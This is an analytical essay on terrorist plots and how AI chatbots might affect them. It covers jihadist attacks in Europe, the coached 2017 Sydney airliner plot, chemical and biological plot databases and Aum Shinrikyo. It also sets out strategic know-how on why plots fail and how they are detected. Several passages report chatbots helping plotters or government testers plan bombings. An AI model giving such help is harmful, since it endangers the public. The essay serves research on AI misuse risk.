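Lone men carried out all nine completed attacks in 2025, and all appear to have been adults. Eight used knives. The ninth drove a car into a crowd in Munich, killing two people and injuring 57. Jihadists injured 81 people in total that year. Teenagers were much more common among the 347 people arrested for jihadist offences, of whom 108 were 18 or younger. Most of the 347 were not suspected of planning an attack, since the offences also include spreading propaganda and joining a terrorist group.

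The row of zeros is probably there because police stop many of the difficult plots early and knives and cars leave little to go wrong, not because jihadists no longer make technical mistakes. By contrast, over the same three years, governments reported to Europol 51 completed left-wing and anarchist attacks, 13 failures and only one foiled plot. Most of these attacks hit buildings and vehicles. The attackers and their methods are too different to give a failure rate for jihadists, but the figures show that failures appear in the statistics when police don't intervene first.

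### Did attackers choose simpler weapons?

If police stop most complex plots and miss many simple ones, would-be attackers have a reason to choose methods that need little knowledge. The data are consistent with attackers responding this way, but also with other explanations.

Jihadists' plans, as well as their attacks, seem to have shifted away from explosives, so police stopping the bombers probably doesn't fully explain the change in attacks. In *Analysis of Jihadi Terrorism Incidents in Western Europe, 2001–2010*, Jordan (2012) covered 85 foiled and launched incidents, about two-thirds of which involved explosives. Simcox (2017), of the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, studied a later set of 142 plots over 29 months and still found explosives the most common choice, followed by edged weapons. In Hacker's data, explosives make up only about a quarter of the weapons in foiled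 plots, where they should be most common if police were simply stopping the bombers. The three researchers used different rules, which makes their figures harder to compare.

The plotters have also changed. Another Combating Terrorism Center article attributes 25 plots in Europe between January 2014 and June 2019 to people whom the authorities had prevented from travelling to join Islamic State. Eight of the plots became attacks. Some of these people acted quickly and crudely, and an unusually high share of the plots involved women and minors. They may have used simple weapons because they lacked training or time, whether or not they were worried about the police.

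Islamic State's decline could also explain the shift to small attacks by individuals, even if nobody learned from failed bomb plots, because a weaker organisation has fewer people to train and direct plotters. A 2016 article, *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe*, predicted that these attacks would become more frequent if the group kept losing ground. The group has since lost its territory, and such attacks now dominate.

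The arrival of teenagers explains less. Adults carried out 20 of the 21 attacks Hacker counted, and even the adult-only plots involved explosives much less often than the plots Jordan counted. But age is only one way plotters can differ. Counts of plots can't separate a change of tactics from a change of people. Researchers would need to follow the same plotters over time to see whether they dropped a bomb plan for a knife, and why.

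The effect AI might have depends on why plotters use knives. If they use them because they can't make anything else, better instructions could bring some of them back to bombs. Instructions alone would help much less if plotters avoid bombs because bomb plots get caught. Searching for instructions can also expose plotters. Europol describes two young men in Belgium who tried to make explosives in 2025 and were caught through their internet searches.

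Technical help could also affect detection if it let one person do work that used to take a group. Based on FFI's figures for individuals and groups, this effect could be large. But it is probably smaller than those figures imply, because individuals tended to use simple weapons, and someone building a bomb alone would still need materials and time.

### Which foiled plots become public

All of these datasets depend on what governments disclose. Nesser warned in his University of Oslo keynote that the first reports of a plot usually come from leaks or intelligence officials. A government may exaggerate a plot to justify new security measures, or to break up a group of extremists who have not yet planned anything. Nesser doubts this is a huge problem in democracies, where other institutions check the security services. But he has found that a case can look quite different by the time it reaches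 trial, so he keeps updating his entries.

Secrecy can also make the counts too low. Hemmingby notes that security services may stop attacks without saying so. A service has good reason to keep quiet if it wants to protect an informant, and plots stopped in secret may never enter a dataset.

Court cases provide firmer evidence, but they also leave gaps. Jordan put a foiled plot in his top category only if it had led to a conviction that showed the plans were serious. Of his 85 incidents, 29 did not qualify, and some of these may have been real plots that prosecutors could not prove.

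As in the United States, what prosecutors need for a conviction affects when police make arrests. European officials told Hacker that they tend to wait longer with minors, because minors are harder to convict in most countries. A teenager's plot may therefore look more advanced than an adult's partly because police waited longer to arrest the teenager.

Europol's figures also depend on national practice, because it counts cases as each government classifies them. Germany reported four completed attacks in 2025 and no foiled ones, yet Europol's report describes German police arresting a man in April on suspicion of preparing a serious act of violence. Britain, which had the high foiling rate in Nesser's data, is missing because it has left the EU.

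The need for evidence may exaggerate the contrast between bomb and knife plots. Explosives in a flat are strong evidence of a plot, while a kitchen knife proves almost nothing unless the owner has told someone what it is for. Some foiled stabbings will therefore fail a test like Nesser's requirement of material steps, and knife plots will look harder to stop than they are.

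## Bomb plots: written instructions, practice and remote coaching

Kempkey and colleagues point out that bomb-making manuals, forums and videos existed long before chatbots. Yet most known bomb plots in the United States and Europe end without an explosion. Early arrests explain much of this, but some bombs, such as the one in Times Square, failed without police involvement, so the instructions may leave out something that a bomber needs.

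### What a manual can't teach

The political scientist Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, explains the gap with two Greek words. *Techne* is abstract technical knowledge, which a manual can contain. *Mētis* is close to tacit knowledge and includes the judgement to handle situations the manual doesn't cover.

Kenney thought the internet gave militants plenty of techne, along with religious and ideological material, but was not much use for passing on mētis. He therefore disagreed with the many people at the time who thought websites could replace training camps. He saw the difficulty of passing on mētis online as one likely reason why al-Qaeda and similar groups had not made more use of online training.

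That last inference is shaky, since a group can neglect a useful tool for other reasons. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen launched an English-language magazine with bomb-making instructions the same year Kenney's article came out. The surviving Boston Marathon bomber later told investigators that he and his brother had used the magazine.

The main argument has held up better. Zammit (2020), in *Operation Silves*, writes that al-Qaeda, and later Islamic State, often struggled to get untrained recruits to build working explosives. Both groups could publish whatever instructions they liked, so they would have had little trouble if instructions had been enough.

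Still, some self-taught bombers succeeded, including the Boston brothers and Anders Breivik, a far-right extremist who built a car bomb alone and killed eight people with it in Oslo in 2011. The Times Square bomber failed despite training in Pakistan. Training is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient, but we can't tell from these cases how much it helps, because most people who follow written instructions and get nowhere never appear in any record.

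Kenney's distinction allows for self-taught bomb-makers, because someone can gain practical skill by practising alone. Breivik spent months on his bomb. But practice takes time, and other people may notice it. In December 2025 the FBI arrested four people in the California desert who were reportedly testing explosive devices for attacks on New Year's Eve. The US attorney general said the arrests had prevented a "massive and horrific terror plot", according to Bloomberg Law's *New Year's Eve Bomb Plot Tied to Extremist Group Halted* (2025). TorchStone Global's *Anatomy of a Foiled Plot*, which draws on the criminal complaint, describes the suspects as "far more aspirational than operational".

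Only one of the 114 American plots in START's table was discovered at the practice stage. This may be because practice is less likely to expose plotters than it seems, or because few plotters practice, so it is hard to say how often practice leads to discovery.

### The Sydney plot of 2017

A live teacher might supply some of what a manual leaves out. In about 2014, Islamic State members in Syria began coaching supporters in other countries by phone and messaging app, which researchers call *virtual planning* or *cybercoaching*. A plot in Sydney is one of the best-documented cases because the trials of two brothers, Khaled and Mahmoud Khayat, put much of the evidence on the public record.

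A third brother, Tarek, was fighting for Islamic State in Syria. In January 2017 he and Khaled began arranging the delivery of a parcel to Sydney. By April, Khaled was also in regular contact with a man the Australian court called "the Controller". Danish journalists have identified him as Basil Hassan, an engineering graduate from Denmark whom the United States had already designated as a planner of attacks abroad. He has never stood trial over the plot and is probably dead.

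By the end of July, the controller and Tarek had worked with the brothers on three plans. The main one was to bomb an airliner flying from Sydney to Abu Dhabi with 400 people on board. Islamic State posted the brothers a partly built bomb for this plan, which Zammit had not seen in earlier coached plots. The controller then talked Khaled through finishing it and commented on the photographs Khaled sent of his progress.

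On 15 July the brothers took the bomb to the airport in the hand luggage of a fourth brother, Amer, who did not know it was there. A check-in agent objected to the weight of the bags. Khaled worried that the conversation had drawn attention to them, so he removed the bomb and took it home, and Amer caught his flight.

In the second plan, the brothers were to make an explosive themselves. The controller sent a video, and Khaled tried to follow it but decided the work was too difficult and dangerous. The third plan was to release a toxic gas in an enclosed public place. On 29 July, Khaled tried to prepare the chemicals and sent the controller photographs, unsure whether he had done it properly. Police arrested him and Mahmoud about an hour later. Forensic evidence later showed that he had not prepared the chemicals properly.

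| Plan | Stage it reached | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb on an airliner | Implementation | Khaled withdrew at the airport after the agent queried the luggage |
| Homemade explosive | Acquiring capability | Khaled gave up; the controller later put off another attempt |
| Toxic gas | Acquiring capability | Police arrested the brothers after Khaled's first attempt had gone wrong |

Australian police had known about the plot for only three days. A foreign intelligence service, Israel's by several accounts, had tipped off the authorities on 26 July, 11 days after the attempt at the airport. Juries convicted both brothers, and in December 2019 a judge sentenced Khaled to 40 years in prison and Mahmoud to 36.

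The attempt on the airliner is hard to classify in START's terms. An outsider interrupted it, but she was enforcing a baggage limit and didn't know there was a bomb. Khaled decided to stop, which the judge put down to self-preservation, so "failed" probably fits better than "foiled". A dataset that recorded a single outcome for the whole plot would most likely list it as foiled, because it ended in arrests. It would not record Khaled's change of mind, the explosive he couldn't make or the chemicals he got wrong.

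### What the coach could and couldn't supply

The controller could supply technical knowledge and, unlike a manual, correct mistakes as they came up. He also supplied a nearly complete bomb. Zammit considers this the plot's key innovation because the brothers didn't need skills they lacked.

The three plans can be roughly compared because the men and the coaches were the same in each. The brothers ended up with what Zammit calls a functioning bomb when they had coaching and a nearly finished device, but with coaching alone they gave up on one weapon and made a mistake with the other. They had these difficulties even though Khaled, who was 49, had fought in the Lebanese army and spent decades in manual trades.

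This is one case, and the tasks were not equally hard. Khaled's lack of chemical skill was also typical. Binder (2025) concludes in *Foundational Datasets* that non-state groups and individuals who pursue chemical or biological weapons generally lack significant skill in those fields. The arrests also cut the coaching short, and with another month the controller might have found Khaled's mistake in the photographs. The evidence does suggest that remote advice helped much less without the partly built bomb, which a chatbot can't send.

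The controller couldn't give Khaled courage or make him report honestly. After the failure at the airport, Khaled told him that Amer had returned the bags on his own initiative, so the controller was planning the next attack with a false account of what had gone wrong.

He also could not have got the bomb past airport security. The Australian Federal Police later took a replica to several airports, and the screening detected it every time. If Khaled had left the bomb in the bag, he would most likely have been arrested sooner. However, nobody had detected the explosive in the parcel from abroad when it entered Australia, and the government afterwards put AU$107 million into security at major airports.

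The controller may also have endangered the plot. The brothers told nobody, and Zammit found no misstep of theirs that drew the attention of the Australian authorities. The warning came from overseas, while several countries were hunting the controller. Nobody has said publicly how the foreign intelligence service learned of the plot, so the leak may have had nothing to do with him, but plotters who take advice from a wanted man run the risk that his communications are being monitored.

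### Coached plots usually failed

Zammit called the Sydney plot the most serious that Australian jihadists had produced, though he was writing before two men attacked a Hanukkah festival at Bondi in December 2025 (Zammit and West, 2026, *The Bondi Attack*). Most coached plots did not get as far. Zammit cites research by Kim Cragin and Ari Weil, who found that Islamic State's virtually planned plots were less likely to kill anyone than either plots the group ran centrally or plots by supporters acting on their own.

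Surprisingly, in the second comparison, people with an expert to consult did worse than people without one. One explanation is that coaches pushed their recruits towards harder attacks. Two of the coached attacks that did kill people, a shooting in Jakarta and the murder of a priest in Normandy, both in 2016, didn't depend on a sophisticated bomb. Another explanation is that coaches often recruited strangers online and couldn't tell who was competent or discreet. In Sydney, the controller avoided this problem by using Tarek's brothers.

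The third possibility is that contact with a coach exposed the plot. Sometimes there was no real plotter. In 2018 a coach in Syria reportedly sent two bombs, with assembly instructions, to a supposed supporter in Lebanon who was actually an intelligence agent.

Coached plots may have failed because the coaches were too ambitious or because they attracted the attention of intelligence services. How much each reason mattered is unknown, but it affects the risk from AI. If ambition was the main problem, a chatbot that encouraged ambitious plans could make plots fail in the same way. But if the main problem was attention from intelligence services, a plotter who got the same advice from software might do better than the coached plotters did.

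### Two ways AI could change bomb plots

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, takes up this difference in a technical report, *AI and Bomb Plots*. GovAI's *Luca Righetti* page lists it among the publications of Righetti, who leads the organisation's work on national security risks from AI. The report separates two channels through which future AI systems could raise the risk:

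- **Technical skill.** AI could give bomb plotters better help than they could get elsewhere.
- **Detection.** AI could make plotters harder to catch, either by giving them better advice on secrecy or by reducing their need to contact other people for support.

A preliminary review of historical cases found precedents for both. GovAI also compares the online mentoring some plotters already get from other terrorists with the growing abilities of AI systems. These systems can increasingly work with images and sound as well as text, help users troubleshoot, and tailor their guidance to each user.

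The Sydney controller did all of these things when he looked at Khaled's photographs and told him what to do next. Some plotters now seem to use chatbots in a similar way. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes plotters using AI for conversational, personalised guidance.

Human mentors with these abilities mostly failed to produce deadly attacks, which makes the comparison less alarming. The comparison also doesn't show that AI has already made bombers more capable. Kempkey and colleagues cite a finding by Wells that no public case appeared to show generative AI giving terrorists a capability they would have struggled to get elsewhere. A possible exception is the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. The plotters had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making, according to *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy,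 2026).

The case for taking the detection channel seriously rests on how many plots the authorities stop. *AI and Bomb Plots* puts this at "a large fraction" of bomb plots, which fits the American and European records. A little arithmetic shows why a high fraction matters. Call the share of plots that outsiders stop *d*, and the chance that a bomb works if nobody stops the plot *s*. Then:

chance of success = (1 − *d*) × *s*

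Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders stop 80% of bomb plots and that 30% of the remaining bombs work. A plot's chance of success is then 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. An AI system that doubled the plotters' technical success rate to 60% would raise this to 12%. A system that instead cut the share of plots stopped from 80% to 60% would have the same effect, because twice as many plots would get through. A system that did both would raise the chance to 24%.

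If outsiders stopped only 20% of plots at first, the same fall of 20 percentage points would matter much less, raising the chance of success by a quarter, from 24% to 30%. Where police already catch most plotters, few plots get through, so even a modest loss of detection increases that number by a large proportion.

The formula assumes that the plotters who newly escape notice are as capable as those who always did, but they may well be less capable. If only 10% of their bombs worked, the fall from 80% to 60% would raise the overall chance from 6% to 8% rather than to 12%. That is still an increase of a third, and it leaves out any technical help the plotters might get from the same AI system.

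GovAI concludes that assessments of AI risk should cover AI's effect on plotters' ability to evade the police as well as dangerous technical knowledge, and that current safety evaluations may be understudying detection. This seems right for the common kinds of test. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that in 2026, US government investigators posing as ordinary users got four leading chatbots to help plan a mass-casualty bombing. That result is worrying, but it can't show whether a real plotter who used a chatbot would be more or less likely to get caught.

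In March 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, how extremists' use of AI had changed both what they could do and the government's efforts to stop them.

A commentary in Breaking Defense (2026) puts less weight on detection. It calls technical incompetence and poor logistics major causes of failed terrorist attacks, and argues that easier access to information can overcome them, especially for people working alone or in small cells. This is plausible for plotters whom nobody notices. But logistics includes things that information can't provide, such as the Sydney brothers' parcel. Early arrests also make it hard to tell how common incompetence is.

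Would-be attackers may also not want help with bombs. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* points out that a group loses time, resources and reputation if it tries a new type of bomb and it fails to explode, while guns and vehicles already work well enough. Better technical advice would lower the risk of failure, but a plotter who can kill people with a car still has little reason to build a bomb.

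### Would a chatbot really be safer for the plotter?

The detection channel depends on plotters getting caught because they looked for help. Some clearly were caught this way, including European teenagers who asked for advice online. A chatbot could have answered at least some of their questions.

Many other plotters talked for different reasons. More than half of the American plots in START's table came to light when the plotters had only communicated their intent. Some wanted accomplices, weapons or approval, and some were probably just boasting. A chatbot might give a lonely plotter some approval, but it can't join his attack or sell him a gun. So the share of plots that outsiders stop would probably fall by much less than the share in which a plotter spoke to someone.

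Asking a chatbot may also create evidence that asking a friend wouldn't, because the company that runs it can keep a written record of the user's questions and act on it. OpenAI says it can disable accounts and work with law enforcement when it detects misuse, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*. An informant has to be in the right place and win a plotter's trust, whereas a company's automated systems can check conversations with users unknown to any police force.

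So far, these records seem to have been more useful after attacks than before them. GNET, a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, looked at a cluster of violent incidents in 2025 and 2026. In nearly every one, existing counterterrorism monitoring had missed the attacker's use of AI. The conversations were on company servers, but there was no established way for them to reach the police. The Counter Extremism Project's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism* notes that chatbot records come under a different legal framework from browsing data, and that courts have barely tested this framework.

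OpenAI's automated moderation systems flagged ChatGPT conversations by the attacker in the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The company's leaders debated whether to tell the police and decided against it, Futurism reports. A human confidant might also have kept quiet. Whether a chatbot is safer for a plotter than a human mentor therefore depends partly on what companies do when their systems flag a conversation, which a test of the model alone can't measure.

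## Chemical and biological plots since 1990, and the case of Aum Shinrikyo

Many AI misuse evaluations concern chemical and biological weapons, which terrorists have used far less often than bombs, guns or knives. START keeps a database of plots and attacks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Binder, who leads START's work on unconventional weapons, reported in January 2025 that the database listed 593 events that took place in 65 countries between 1990 and 2024. His team used only public sources and counted events involving insurgent armies and cults as well as terrorist cells.

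### Few attacks and few deaths

Of the 593 events, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. The other 309 ended earlier, because the authorities stepped in or the plotters gave up or failed. About 237 of the 284 attacks and attempts (83.5%) involved a chemical agent, and only 28 involved a biological one. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt in the database has used a toxin, a poison that a living thing produces. Toxins don't infect people, so none of these attacks could have started an epidemic.

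Over the 35 years, CBRN weapons killed at least 546 people and injured at least 5,845. The deaths average about 16 a year worldwide, slightly more than one attacker caused with a truck in New Orleans on a single day in 2025. START could confirm CBRN deaths in only 65 of the 284 attacks and attempts, and for another 28 there was too little public information to count the deaths. (Binder's report gives the share with confirmed deaths as 31.3%, but 65 of 284 is 23%.)

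The number of events rose quickly in the early 1990s and has mostly fallen since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten events. A few groups caused most of the peaks in attacks: Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place in or near an active insurgency, and since 2021 every recorded attack has been in Ukraine or Russia. Binder thinks researchers have wrongly treated insurgents and terrorists as one problem. Insurgents often have more money and a more stable place to work, so they can practice in ways that a cell hiding from the police rarely can.

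START also sorts the events by motive:

| Motive | Events | Attacks or attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Islamist | 199 | 70 |
| Ethnonationalist | 126 | 56 |
| Unknown | 60 | 45 |
| Cult | 44 | 27 |
| Criminal, with a possible ideological element | 43 | 12 |
| Left-wing | 41 | 28 |
| Right-wing | 22 | 2 |
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 22 |
| All others | 36 | 22 |

Binder turns these figures into a "success" percentage for each motive, but this measures only the share of events that got as far as an attempt. All 22 events involving anti-abortion extremists were attacks, but that doesn't show that they were the most capable plotters. More likely, the plots they dropped left no public trace, or their methods were so simple that there was little to drop.

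### Education, skill and access

START has a second database, of 541 people who used or tried to use CBRN weapons between 1932 and 2024. It might seem to be the place to check Binder's conclusion that these plotters generally lacked the relevant skills, but START could establish the education of only 148 of them:

| Education | People |
|---|---|
| Less than high school | 5 |
| High school | 38 |
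| Some undergraduate | 51 |
| Some postgraduate | 54 |
| Unknown | 393 |

Of the 148, 105 had at least some university education, and the most common field among those with a known background was medicine. The finding about skill therefore depends more on START's reading of the cases than on its education figures. These figures don't refute Binder, though, because journalists are probably more likely to mention that a suspect has a degree than that he has none, and a medical degree isn't training in weapons.

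The same database contains an awkward fact for anyone who thinks expertise is the main barrier. Twelve people, each acting alone, carried out plots that killed five or more, and between them they killed 203. All 12 had criminal motives. START knows of an advanced education for only one of them and thinks the other 11 probably had none. (These deaths are not a subset of the 546, which come from the database of ideological events and a much shorter period.)

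Access may explain part of this. START has begun a third database, of purely criminal events, with 71 cases so far, mostly from 2014 to 2023. Binder notes that many involved insiders, who could already get at chemicals or facilities through their work. At least 64 people were killed and at least 3,180 injured across the 71 cases. Some of the worst casualty counts were unintended, with perpetrators who either didn't know what would happen or didn't care.

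Killing several people with a poison therefore doesn't seem to require much expertise, and a chatbot would add little to what these criminals could already do. Expertise matters more for the larger, more difficult attacks that some ideological groups have wanted to carry out. The data can't explain why so few ideological plotters copied the criminals. Binder asks for more research on how terrorists choose their weapons, which might explain this.

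### Plotters who switched weapons

START found that the plotters abandoned the CBRN plan themselves in 32 of the 309 events that never became attacks, and that in at least 12 of these they moved on to a conventional plot. Binder's examples include a British couple who in 2016 first planned to use a toxin and then turned to a bomb. According to Binder, the Sydney cell of 2017 had also considered and dropped a chemical attack before taking the bomb to the airport, and then went back to the chemical plan.

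This is *substitution*, in which a plotter who finds one weapon too hard picks another. The figure of 12 is a minimum, because some of the other 20 groups may have switched without anyone finding out. Binder also suspects that some successful conventional attackers had first looked into chemical or biological weapons. If they never told anyone, their attacks would appear in other databases as ordinary bombings or shootings.

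Substitution makes it harder to say what counts as prevention. A plotter who gives up on a toxin and buys a gun may kill more people than he would have with the toxin. Binder mentions, but does not endorse, the idea that a government might prefer to leave a plotter struggling with a chemical weapon because a conventional weapon is more likely to work.

The same applies to chatbots. A chatbot that refuses all questions about toxins may prevent a toxin attack but leave the plotter free to choose something simpler, and an evaluation that looked only at CBRN weapons would miss that switch. Accurate advice could also push plotters away from these weapons by showing them how hard the work is, but a chatbot that made the work easier might keep some plotters going who would otherwise have switched. Thirty-two cases are far too few to predict which effect would be larger.

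### How these plots came to light

Informants and undercover agents appear much less often in these plots than in the American jihadist cases. Binder said in an October 2024 talk, summarised in START's *UWT Program Lead Presents on Terrorist CBRN Plot Interdiction*, that chance encounters with police revealed a high proportion of CBRN plots, while informants, undercover agents and stings revealed relatively few.

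If that is right, it weakens the argument that chatbots will protect CBRN plotters by replacing risky human contacts, because a plotter whom police find by chance would be no safer for having asked a chatbot instead of a person. But Binder also warned that surveillance, especially electronic surveillance by the US government, probably exposed more of these plots than public records show. Many cases in the database list a "probable cause search", meaning that police had enough evidence to justify a search. He thinks surveillance tips probably led to many of those searches.

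A 2021 article, *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry*, reached similar results from an earlier version of the data. Interdictions often came from probable cause searches and surveillance, but the reason for the interdiction was also often unknown. The pattern varied greatly with the plotters' motives. These results are weak evidence about detection, because the most secret methods are the most likely to fall into the "unknown" group.

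This article and a mathematical model of CBRN plots both use the POICN database, which Binder and Ackerman (2021) introduced in *Pick Your POICN* with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. The model treats a plot as a chain of stages. At each stage, the plotters may move on, stay where they are, give up or get caught. The modelers estimated the probability of each from past cases, giving more weight to cases involving the kind of plotter they wanted to simulate. They found correlations between perpetrator type, weapon and outcome.

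This comes closer than any count of attacks to measuring where plots stop. However, POICN has a separate code for groups that failed to produce a viable weapon, and the researchers counted those groups as having abandoned their plots, reasoning that a group without a weapon has no choice but to stop. That is sensible for a model of police work, but for AI the difference between failing to produce a weapon and abandoning a plot is important.

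Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 plots reach the stage of acquiring a weapon. Police stop 50, the plotters abandon 30, and 20 continue. If the arrested plotters were like the rest, then without the police 40 of the 100 plots would have continued and 60 would have been abandoned. Better advice might save many of those 60 if most of the plotters gave up because they couldn't make the weapon, but it would save few if most had lost interest or become frightened.

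The model also assumes that plotters pursue one CBRN agent at a time, but START's newer database has 51 events in which plotters explored both chemical and biological agents. Aum Shinrikyo was one group that pursued both.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Most plotters are arrested too early to show what they could have done, so a group that the police left alone for years is unusually informative. Aum Shinrikyo began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, came to predict an apocalypse that only his followers would survive. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek suggests that a humiliating defeat in Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections led the cult to try to start the apocalypse itself.

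By 1995 Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan and offices in three other countries. According to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center, it had access to hundreds of millions of dollars in donations and recruited from the best-educated people in Japan. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

Aum also had time, because it went on operating for years after its members killed a follower who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. Neighbours once complained about a foul smell from one of the group's buildings. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo subway attack.

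Between 1990 and 1993, Aum Shinrikyo tried several times to attack people with biological agents, but is not known to have harmed anyone with them. Its chemical programme produced the nerve agent sarin, which members released in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill. The cult also tried to assassinate individuals with other chemical agents. Most of these attempts failed, but in December 1994 its members murdered a man in Osaka with the nerve agent VX.

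The sarin attacks were terrible, but they fell far short of Asahara's aims. *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* describes those aims as the overthrow of the Japanese government and a war between the United States and Japan.

### Why the biological programme failed

Most of the detailed evidence comes from a project at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) presents the findings, and a second edition (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) adds to them. Bleek helped with the early stages of the project, so his account is only partly independent of theirs.

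Aum's weapons work suffered because nobody wanted to give Asahara bad news. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that many of the cult's top leaders worked on the weapons themselves and often exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please him. Members used the cult's first biological product even though the cult's own test had shown that it had no effect.

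The cult also rushed, attempting its first biological attacks within months of losing the election. Bleek describes its short attention span, first in its hunt for military equipment and later in its biological work. Members spent time on plasma guns, giant mirrors in space and earthquake machines. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes similar troubles in the chemical and nuclear projects to fantastical thinking, self-imposed ideological constraints and capricious leadership.

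Fear of the police also made the cult shelve its weapons programmes several times, although Danzig's team, quoted by CNAS, called the police pursuit "remarkably lax". In autumn 1990 the police arrested three leaders for buying land fraudulently, not knowing that the cult was building chemical weapons facilities on it. The cult expected a raid, dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and didn't seriously return to biological weapons until 1992. Fear of being traced limited where members could look for biological materials.

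Measures of detection usually count arrests, so they would miss most of the effect that fear of the police had on Aum Shinrikyo. The three arrests in 1990 had nothing to do with weapons, but they delayed the group's biological programme by more than a year. A chatbot that made the group less worried about the police could have prevented that delay, even if it didn't change the group's real chance of getting caught.

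The other main problem was a lack of hands-on experience. The head of the biological programme was working outside his specialty. Danzig thought biological weapons required "a hands-on feel", while in chemistry, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe."

The two programmes make a useful comparison because they shared a leader, a source of money and a culture of secrecy. Asahara was just as capricious towards the chemists, and they still made a weapon that killed people, so bad management can't fully explain why the biological programme failed. Either biology was harder or the cult had better chemists than biologists, and we can't tell which from a single cult. Neither explanation implies that chemical weapons are easy to make. Danzig's remark about recipes applied to people with training, which most of the plotters in START's database seem to have lacked.

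### Knowledge that belongs to a team

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, places the Aum case in a longer history. She argues that using materials, equipment and published science to make a biological weapon is harder than getting them. Analysts often assume that anyone who has all three can make one. She thinks this assumption comes from nuclear weapons, for which getting the material is a huge obstacle.

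Besides tacit knowledge, she stresses *communal knowledge*, which a team creates by working together and which no single member has in full. One member may understand production and another testing, but the project depends on how well they coordinate, and hiring them does not ensure that they will coordinate well.

Secrecy damages both kinds of knowledge. People learn a craft by watching each other, comparing results and admitting mistakes, and a covert programme has to restrict all of these. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) finds that the organisational problems that held back large state programmes also affected Aum Shinrikyo, and that secrecy makes them worse.

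Tacit knowledge also fades without practice, so Aum's repeated stops and starts would have set the group back, though the interviews aren't enough to tell how much its members forgot. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains that experience with one biological agent transfers poorly to another. A group that gives up on one agent and tries a second, as Aum did, is largely starting again.

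Her 2014 book compares Aum with four governments. These figures come from *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a reader's collection of extracts from it:

| Programme | Duration | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 60 years | About $35 billion | Several agents in weapons; engineered agents stayed exploratory |
| United States | 27 years | About $700 million | A small arsenal |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
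| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassinations only |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | Failure at every stage |

Even leading scientists needed years to adapt. She told Hear This Idea that a Soviet institute recruited some of the country's best virologists in the 1970s, and that they took about five years to learn weapons work with experienced weapons scientists teaching them. American veterans told her that their programme, which had no such teachers, needed about two decades.

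Armies want weapons that they can store, aim and rely on, but a terrorist group may settle for much less. State programmes therefore probably make the barrier look higher than it is for someone who wants only to cause fear or kill a few people. They are a better guide to how difficult it would be to cause mass casualties, but they don't help much in understanding the twelve criminals in START's database, who needed neither a programme nor a team.

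Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also noticed that experts' first impressions could be wrong. She asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, and he said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the work stage by stage, he thought of something else they would have to know at each one, and by the end he had changed his mind. Former American weapons scientists did the same. Designers of AI evaluations often rely on expert judgement, and these conversations suggest that an expert who rates a whole plan at once may give a more alarming answer than one who considers each stage.

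### Would a chatbot have helped?

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) uses the same history to argue that chatbots could be dangerous. Aum's head of biology may have misunderstood something basic about his subject. When Sandbrink asked ChatGPT about the topic in June 2023, it readily gave the relevant information. A search engine could have found it too, but only for someone who knew what to look for. Chatbots can combine many sources, explain them to a beginner and raise points that the user didn't know to ask about.

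That last ability is the strongest part of the argument. A reader who misunderstands a manual gets no correction from it. A colleague could correct him, but in a secretive cult whose leaders were competing to please Asahara, a colleague might have kept quiet, or might not have known either. A chatbot would not have been competing for Asahara's approval.

Aum's members had seen their product fail a test and used it anyway, so correct information would not have helped unless somebody acted on it. Sandbrink acknowledges that Aum's biological work failed for other reasons as well, and describes the risks discussed in the article as still largely speculative.

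The disagreement is partly about how much tacit knowledge software can supply. Sandbrink divides it into three kinds:

- *Somatic* knowledge is in the body, like the muscle memory for handling laboratory tools. Chatbots may hardly affect it.
- *Weak* tacit knowledge could go into words, but nobody has written it down properly. Small adjustments that a laboratory makes to a standard method are an example. A chatbot that adapts its advice to the user might supply some of it.
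- *Communal* knowledge comes from combining several fields. A system trained on all of those fields might supply some of this too.

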